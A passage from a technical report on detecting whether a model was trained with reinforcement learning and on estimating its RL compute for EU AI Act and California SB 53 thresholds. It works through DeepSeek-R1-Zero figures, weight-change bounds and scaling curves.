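The difficulty is in the last factor, which depends on how often $b$ appears in models that already show $a$. It equals the simple ratio for $b$ only if the two signatures are independent within each method.

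Suppose a verifier has a model and its parent, and initially thinks RL and SFT equally likely. The rates in this example are invented. A high share of unchanged weights appears after 80 per cent of RL stages and 20 per cent of SFT stages, so finding it multiplies the odds of RL by 4. Nearly unchanged singular values appear after 75 per cent of RL stages and 25 per cent of SFT stages, so on their own they would multiply the odds by 3. If the two signatures were independent, finding both would raise the odds to 12 to 1, a 92 per cent probability of RL.

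But small training steps produce both signatures. Most SFT stages with many unchanged weights used small steps, so they also barely change the singular values. If 80 per cent of the SFT stages with many unchanged weights show this second signature, compared with 90 per cent of such RL stages, it multiplies the odds of RL by only 1.125, and the probability of RL is 82 per cent.

The verifier has also left out distillation. Add a third possibility, equally likely beforehand, that the stage was distillation from a closely related RL-trained model. Add a positive membership test as well, and assume that it is independent of the other two signatures because it depends on the training data:

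| Stage | Many weights unchanged | Of those, singular values nearly unchanged | Membership test positive | All three | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 80% | 90% | 60% | 43.2% | 58% |
| Distillation from a related RL model | 75% | 80% | 50% | 30.0% | 40% |
| Ordinary SFT | 20% | 80% | 10% | 1.6% | 2% |

The three signatures nearly rule out ordinary SFT, but they hardly separate RL from distillation, because a developer can distil from a teacher on the same problems that RL would use. More signatures of the same kinds would barely help. The verifier would need evidence that differs between the two cases, such as training records or the teacher itself.

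Real signatures overlap in much the same way. Training in small steps on text close to the model's own output affects the number of unchanged weights, the singular values and the KL divergence from the parent. Concentrating probability on fewer answers lowers entropy and diversity, raises the agreement between answers that some tests use to measure confidence, and makes sampled solutions more alike, which is what Min-kNN Distance measures. The vocabulary of reasoning traces and the results of membership tests both depend mainly on the training data. A verifier with eight positive results may therefore have only about three separate pieces of evidence.

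The final table gives the typical result for each method. "Related" means that the teacher and student share a parent or write similar text.

| Signature | SFT on outside text | RLHF or DPO | Verifiable-reward RL | SFT on an RL-trained model's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights unchanged from the parent | 6–15% | 50–88%, mostly measured on DPO and its relatives | about 68–86% | probably many if the teacher is related, few if not |
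| Singular values | shift by up to 8.6%, but hardly at all in light runs | almost unchanged | almost unchanged | probably as for SFT, unless the teacher is related |
| KL divergence from the parent at equal skill | large | untested for RLHF; large for SimPO on outside text | small | small in a toy task; large when R1 taught a small Qwen model |
| Diversity of answers | falls, often sharply | falls | falls mainly on the trained tasks | falls towards the teacher's range |
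| Calibration | better or worse, depending on the data | often worse | often overconfident | mixed |
| Length | follows the examples | longer answers if the reward model favours them | longer or shorter reasoning | follows the teacher |
| Odd wording in reasoning | limited by the examples | little evidence | possible, mainly on tasks new to the model | inherited unless the developer edits it out |
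| Membership of training problems | detectable | weakly detectable | weakly detectable | weakly detectable |

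## Estimating the compute spent on RL

A verifier who has established that a developer used RL still has to estimate how much compute it took. RL compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to generate rollouts, score them and update the weights. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one addition or multiplication. Laws in California and the European Union impose duties based on a model's total compute, which can include RL compute under both laws.

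### Operations that count in law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists it as Chapter 138 of that year's statutes. According to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the act covers general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ integer or floating-point operations, including those used in the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification. The summary doesn't explain how to count the operations used to generate rollouts.

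The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP. Its provider must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies this rule. They don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They set several thresholds:

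| Training compute | Consequence |
|---|---|
| More than $10^{23}$ FLOP, for a model that generates language, or images or video from text | The Commission normally treats it as a general-purpose model |
| More than $10^{25}$ FLOP in total | The law presumes systemic risk |
| A modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute | The company that made the modification becomes the provider of the new model |
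| The same, if that company can't find out or estimate the original figure | The limit is a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and otherwise a third of $10^{23}$ |

For the $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold, a developer should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", but for a model without systemic risk, only the compute that contributes directly to changes in the weights. The annex on counting compute mentions pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, but not RL.

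Rollouts most resemble synthetic data, for which discarded samples also count. If a developer privately generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the operations used to generate all 100 count. By the same reasoning, the operations for every rollout should count towards $10^{25}$, even if the rollout leads to no update. Under the narrower definition, it is less clear whether generating rollouts counts at all.

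When calculating the total, developers may leave out evaluations, failed experiments, the training of reward models, and the training of parent models used in distillation. If a developer trains many specialists with RL and distils them into one student, then on a plain reading of the guidelines, the RL on the specialists doesn't count. It would count if the developer averaged the specialists' weights instead, because the guidelines include the compute behind any weights that a developer merges.

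### The formula

An RL run repeats one step many times, so its compute is a product:

$$C_{\text{RL}} \approx S \times Q \times G \times T \times \big(c_{\text{gen}} + c_{\text{score}} + c_{\text{grad}}\big)$$

$S$ is the number of steps, $Q$ the number of prompts per step, $G$ the number of rollouts per prompt and $T$ the mean number of tokens in a rollout. The three terms in brackets are the operations per token for generation, scoring and the gradient update.

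For ordinary training, the Commission approximates total compute as $C \approx 6PD$, where $P$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. Of the six operations per weight per token, two go to the forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, and four to the backward pass, which computes the gradient. Generating a token takes only a forward pass and training on one takes both, so $c_{\text{gen}} \approx 2P$ and $c_{\text{grad}} \approx 6P$. The gradient term grows in proportion to the number of updates made on each batch.

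The compute needed for scoring depends on the reward. A program that compares two numbers adds almost nothing, while a reward model with $P_r$ weights adds about $2P_r$ FLOPs for each token it processes. The KL penalty adds another $2P$ per token, because the reference model also processes every rollout. With a checking program and a KL penalty, the total is about $10P$ FLOPs per token.

A developer that counted only the gradient updates would report $6P$ per token, and the full figure would be 67 per cent higher. The Commission asks for estimates within 30 per cent, so the choice of definition alone can put an estimate outside the permitted error.

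### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* gives most of the numbers for this estimate. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts each, or 5.32 million rollouts. DeepSeek generated them in blocks of 8,192, split each block into 16 batches, and used each batch for one update.

The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token, because it is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through a few of many parallel parts. With $P$ set to the 37 billion active weights, each token takes about $3.7\times10^{11}$ FLOP.

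The missing number is the mean rollout length. DeepSeek plots it as a curve but doesn't state it, and describes the traces as running from hundreds to thousands of tokens. The table therefore tries several values:

| Mean length of an answer (tokens) | Total tokens | RL compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $5.3\times10^{9}$ | $2.0\times10^{21}$ |
| 5,000 | $2.7\times10^{10}$ | $9.9\times10^{21}$ |
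| 10,000 | $5.3\times10^{10}$ | $2.0\times10^{22}$ |
| Every answer at the length limit | $2.1\times10^{11}$ | $7.8\times10^{22}$ |

These figures leave out the prompts and the part of the attention calculation that grows with the length of the text. Leaving out the attention part makes the last row too low, because its answers are tens of thousands of tokens long.

The hardware gives a separate estimate. The Commission's formula for it is

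$$C = N \times L \times H \times U$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $L$ the time in seconds, $H$ each chip's peak speed and $U$ the average utilization. DeepSeek used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. If the H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, for which the Commission uses 989 trillion FLOP per second, full utilization would give $3.6\times10^{23}$ FLOP. At 50 per cent, the value that the Commission assumes in its own worked examples, the total is $1.8\times10^{23}$.

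Assuming 50 per cent utilization gives an estimate 18 times the one for 5,000-token answers. For it to be correct, the average answer would have needed about 92,000 tokens, but DeepSeek never allowed more than 65,536. The true utilization was probably far below 50 per cent. Generating text one token at a time leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, and chips also wait for the longest answers in a batch and for new weights.

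The gap between the two estimates could decide a legal question. Suppose a company applied the same RL to a general-purpose model without systemic risk and could not find out how much compute the original model was trained with. The limit would be $3.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP. The hardware estimate at 50 per cent utilization is five times the limit, while the token estimate at 5,000 tokens per answer is less than a third of it. Both methods are legitimate, but the hardware method is accurate only if the developer measured utilization during the run.

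### What the weights reveal about the number of steps

A verifier without DeepSeek's report would have to infer the factors of the formula from the model. The number of steps is the most promising factor to recover, because every step changes at least some weights.

Update sparsity, the share of weights that training leaves unchanged, is a poor way to estimate the number of RL steps. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that it gradually declined during PPO training of models with 1 and 4 billion weights. But it doesn't reliably show which of two separate runs took more steps. In a PRIME run by Mukherjee and colleagues, about 80 per cent of the weights ended unchanged. R1-Zero took more than 20 times as many steps, yet 86 per cent of its weights were unchanged. Wu and colleagues also list three models trained with RL from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in which 85.7, 76.7 and 46.5 per cent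 of the weights were unchanged.

The R1-Zero figure also shows how little weights can move over a long run. At R1-Zero's learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, about ten full steps in one direction take a weight near 0.01 to a new BF16 value. If the parent model's weights are of typical size, most of them ended the 10,400-step run within ten or twenty steps' distance of where they started.

The weight that moved farthest gives a firmer result, because of the limit that Miahi and Belilovsky proved on the size of an Adam step. If a step can move a weight by at most $\kappa$ times the learning rate $\eta$, and the largest change in any weight is $d$, the run must have had at least

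$$S \ge \frac{d}{\kappa\,\eta}$$

steps. The multiple $\kappa$ is 10 with Adam's default settings and about 1.4 with the usual settings for large language models. Setting $\kappa = 1$ gives a realistic estimate but not a guaranteed minimum. For a largest change of $3\times10^{-4}$, the results are:

| Learning rate | Minimum steps, $\kappa = 10$ | Minimum steps, $\kappa = 1.4$ | Estimate, $\kappa = 1$ |
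|---|---|---|---|
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 60 | 429 | 600 |
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | 10 | 72 | 100 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 6 | 43 | 60 |
| $1\times10^{-4}$ | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The bound applies to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so a verifier who doesn't know the learning rate can't use it to bound the number of steps alone. In Miahi and Belilovsky's runs, rates much above $5\times10^{-6}$ made RL unstable, which gives some guidance on the likely rate, but Adewuyi and colleagues used $10^{-4}$ when they trained only 1 per cent of the weights.

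Rounding also loosens the bound slightly, because each stored value can differ from the true one by up to half the distance to its neighbour. For a weight near 0.01, a recorded change of $3\times10^{-4}$ could come from a real change of $2.4\times10^{-4}$, which lowers the first bound in the second row from 10 steps to 8.

The bound can show that a developer has understated the number of steps, which is the kind of misreporting a regulator worries about. If a developer trained for 400 steps at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$ with the usual settings, no weight could have moved by more than 0.0017. A change of 0.005 would need at least 1,191 steps, so a claim of 400 would be false unless the learning rate was higher.

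But the bound can be far below the true number of steps. It would reach R1-Zero's 10,400 steps only if some weight had moved in the same direction by the maximum amount at every step. Gradients usually change sign long before the end of such a run, and steps that cancel don't show up in the final weights.

Using the wrong parent checkpoint would also distort this bound. DeepSeek started R1's SFT at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, about 17 times its RL rate, so six steps of SFT could move a weight by $3\times10^{-4}$.

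According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the second round of SFT started again from the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The first RL stage therefore affected R1 only through SFT answers written by the checkpoint it had trained. A weight comparison could not measure the steps of that stage, even with every checkpoint from which R1's weights descend. It is also unclear whether the guidelines count the stage's compute. The stage improved R1's capabilities, which suggests that they do, but it also trained a parent model for what amounts to distillation, which suggests that they don't.

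### Batch size, answer length and discarded answers

Even an exact step count would not be enough to calculate the compute, because the other factors in the formula hardly affect the size of the weight change. Adam cancels out the gradient's overall scale, so a step moves a weight by about one learning rate at most, whether the batch has 128 answers or 8,192. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, so successive steps cancel less and the weights may move farther, but a higher learning rate or a more uniform set of problems could have the same effect.

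The original GRPO averages the loss over each answer's tokens, so an answer of 20,000 tokens has the same weight in the update as one of 500, although it takes 40 times as much compute.

The table shows three imaginary runs on a model with R1-Zero's 37 billion active weights. Each has 1,000 steps and the same learning rate:

| Run | Prompts per step | Answers per prompt | Tokens per answer | RL compute (FLOP) |
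|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 8 | 500 | $2.4\times10^{19}$ |
| B | 32 | 16 | 5,000 | $9.5\times10^{20}$ |
| C | 128 | 64 | 20,000 | $6.1\times10^{22}$ |

Run C uses 2,560 times as much compute as run A, but the bound on movement is identical for all three.

A verifier can get some evidence about answer length during training by measuring the length of the finished model's answers to hard problems. For R1-Zero, this would overestimate the mean over training, because its answers grew longer throughout. It would also be misleading if the developer had shortened the model's reasoning afterwards.

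When all the answers in a group receive the same reward, they use compute but contribute nothing to the update through the reward. If a model solves a question with probability $p$, all 16 of its answers receive the same reward with probability $p^{16}+(1-p)^{16}$. This is 85 per cent for a question the model solves once in a hundred attempts, and 44 per cent for one it solves 95 per cent of the time. R1-Zero quickly reached an accuracy of 90 to 95 per cent on the easier levels of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. If its training questions included many of similar difficulty, a large share of the later rollouts would have had no effect through the reward. A developer can also discard answers for reasons such as corrupted text or a failed test machine, and the model contains no record of them.

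### Performance as a gauge

A verifier could instead estimate how much RL compute a model would have needed to perform as well as it does, if accuracy rises predictably with compute. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted such curves. Their curve is S-shaped:

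$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$R_0$ is the performance before RL, $A$ the level at which the curve flattens out, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute needed for half the gain, and $B$ the steepness. A developer who knows these values can use the early part of a run to predict the rest. The verifier has the reverse problem, and must solve for $C$:

$$C = C_{\text{mid}}\left(\frac{f}{1-f}\right)^{1/B}, \qquad f = \frac{R - R_0}{A - R_0}$$

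Here $f$ is the share of the possible gain that the model has achieved. When $f$ is close to 1, a tiny change in it produces a large change in $C$. R1-Zero's scores illustrate this if $B$ is 1 and the plateau takes one of three assumed values:

| Assumed plateau $A$ | Share of the gain achieved | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97% | 30 times $C_{\text{mid}}$ |
| 85% | 90% | 9 times $C_{\text{mid}}$ |
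| 90% | 84% | 5 times $C_{\text{mid}}$ |

The estimate varies sixfold depending on an assumption that the verifier can't check. If the plateau is 80 per cent, a measured score of 79.0 instead of 77.9 would double the estimate. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so a difference of one percentage point is well within the measurement error.

The curve's parameters also depend on the training recipe, so a verifier would have to know the recipe to choose the curve. Khatri and colleagues found that recipes reach different plateaus, and that details such as the off-policy algorithm mainly change how much compute a model needs to approach its plateau. Even a single run may not follow one smooth curve. R1-Zero's accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the limit on answer length, and Wu and colleagues found that accuracy fluctuated during PPO training while sparsity steadily fell.

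Entropy has the same weakness as performance as a measure of RL compute, since it drops early in RL and then barely changes. Distillation removes the link between performance and RL compute, because a student model can score well without any RL of its own.

### Estimates from what developers disclose

Outside estimates of RL compute therefore rely mainly on published training details, which are scarce. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) note in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, that among the companies with reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its methods or how it allocated compute. They base much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies.

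DeepSeek's figures allow a comparison with pretraining. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) quotes DeepSeek as saying that the full training of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours. More recently, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports the GPU-hours used on Nvidia H200s for each stage.

| Training | GPU-hours | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero's RL | 101,000 | 3.6% of DeepSeek-V3's total |
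| R1-Zero, R1 and the creation of R1's SFT data | 147,000 | 5.3% of DeepSeek-V3's total |
| SFT of the Indic model | about 17,205 | 32% of the hours listed |
| RL of the Indic model | 763 | 1.4% of the hours listed |

These shares are in GPU-hours. Pretraining usually keeps chips busier than RL does, so RL's share of the operations is probably smaller.

At 50 per cent utilization, V3's GPU-hours come to about $5.0\times10^{24}$ FLOP, which is half the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The R1 work adds at most about 5 per cent. To reach a third of V3's total, a company that applied R1-Zero's RL to V3 would have needed about nine times as many GPU-hours as that RL used. In this case, RL would hardly affect the model's legal status.

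But neither example is a good guide to the largest developers' current models. R1-Zero dates from the beginning of large-scale RL on checkable rewards, and the Indic model had only 40 RL steps. Each of those steps took 19 GPU-hours on H200s, about twice as many as an R1-Zero step took on H800s, even though an H200 is at least as fast. The number of steps is therefore a poor way to compare compute, even between two developers who disclose it.

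Published totals also differ in what they include. The Indic model's ledger leaves out tests, discarded runs, retries and translation. If its developers trained on unpublished translated text, the Commission's rules would count the operations used to generate it. The ledger also begins with continued pretraining, so it probably omits the pretraining of an earlier model. DeepSeek's total of 147,000 hours leaves out preliminary experiments with a 30-billion-weight model, which the Commission's rules would probably exclude as exploratory research.

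Transcription errors can affect the estimate more than any of these choices. *DeepResearchEval* includes a test case in which someone wrote V3's total as "2,788M" GPU-hours instead of 2.788M, which overstates it a thousandfold.

### Records that would narrow the range

A record is more useful the more factors of the formula it determines. Suppose a verifier has only the finished model and assumes 100 to 20,000 steps, 128 to 8,192 answers per step, a mean length of 500 to 20,000 tokens, and $6P$ to $12P$ operations per token. These ranges are assumptions chosen to include R1-Zero and smaller runs. The highest total is then about a million times the lowest.

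| Records the verifier has, each added to the ones above | Highest total divided by lowest |
|---|---|
| Finished model only | 1,024,000 |
| Intermediate checkpoints, numbered by step | 5,120 |
| Training configuration, with batch size | 80 |
| Complete rollout logs | 2 |
| Rule on which operations count, and the algorithm used | about 1 |

Knowing only the parent checkpoint and the learning rate is less useful. If the largest weight change were 0.003 and the learning rate $3\times10^{-6}$, then with the usual optimizer settings the run must have had at least 715 steps. That raises the bottom of the range sevenfold but leaves the top unchanged.

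Intermediate checkpoints are useful because the verifier can check them against one another. Between two checkpoints 400 steps apart, no weight should have moved farther than 400 steps allow. Storing them can take little space. Miahi and Belilovsky sent 108-megabyte files of changed weights for a 7-billion-weight model. If a developer kept one such file every eight steps, a run as long as R1-Zero's would produce 1,300 files, or about 140 gigabytes. The same number of full copies would take 18 terabytes.

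Rollout logs show the mean rollout length and which answers the developer discarded, but a developer could shorten or invent the logs. A verifier with the checkpoint that supposedly wrote a logged answer could compute the probability it assigns to each token. An answer invented with another model would usually be less likely under that checkpoint than the checkpoint's own text. This proposed check is untested, and it can't reveal answers that the developer left out of the log.

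GPU-hours are the most useful single record. If utilization could be anywhere from 1 to 50 per cent, the highest compute estimate from GPU-hours is 50 times the lowest, compared with 80 times when the verifier knows both the number of steps and the batch size. Erben and colleagues point out that compute providers can potentially confirm usage without seeing proprietary information. They also suggest checking whether different methods of measurement agree, which for R1-Zero would require DeepSeek's measured utilization and mean answer length. A provider's bill doesn't separate RL from a developer's other work on the same chips, so the verifier would also need a record of when each job ran.
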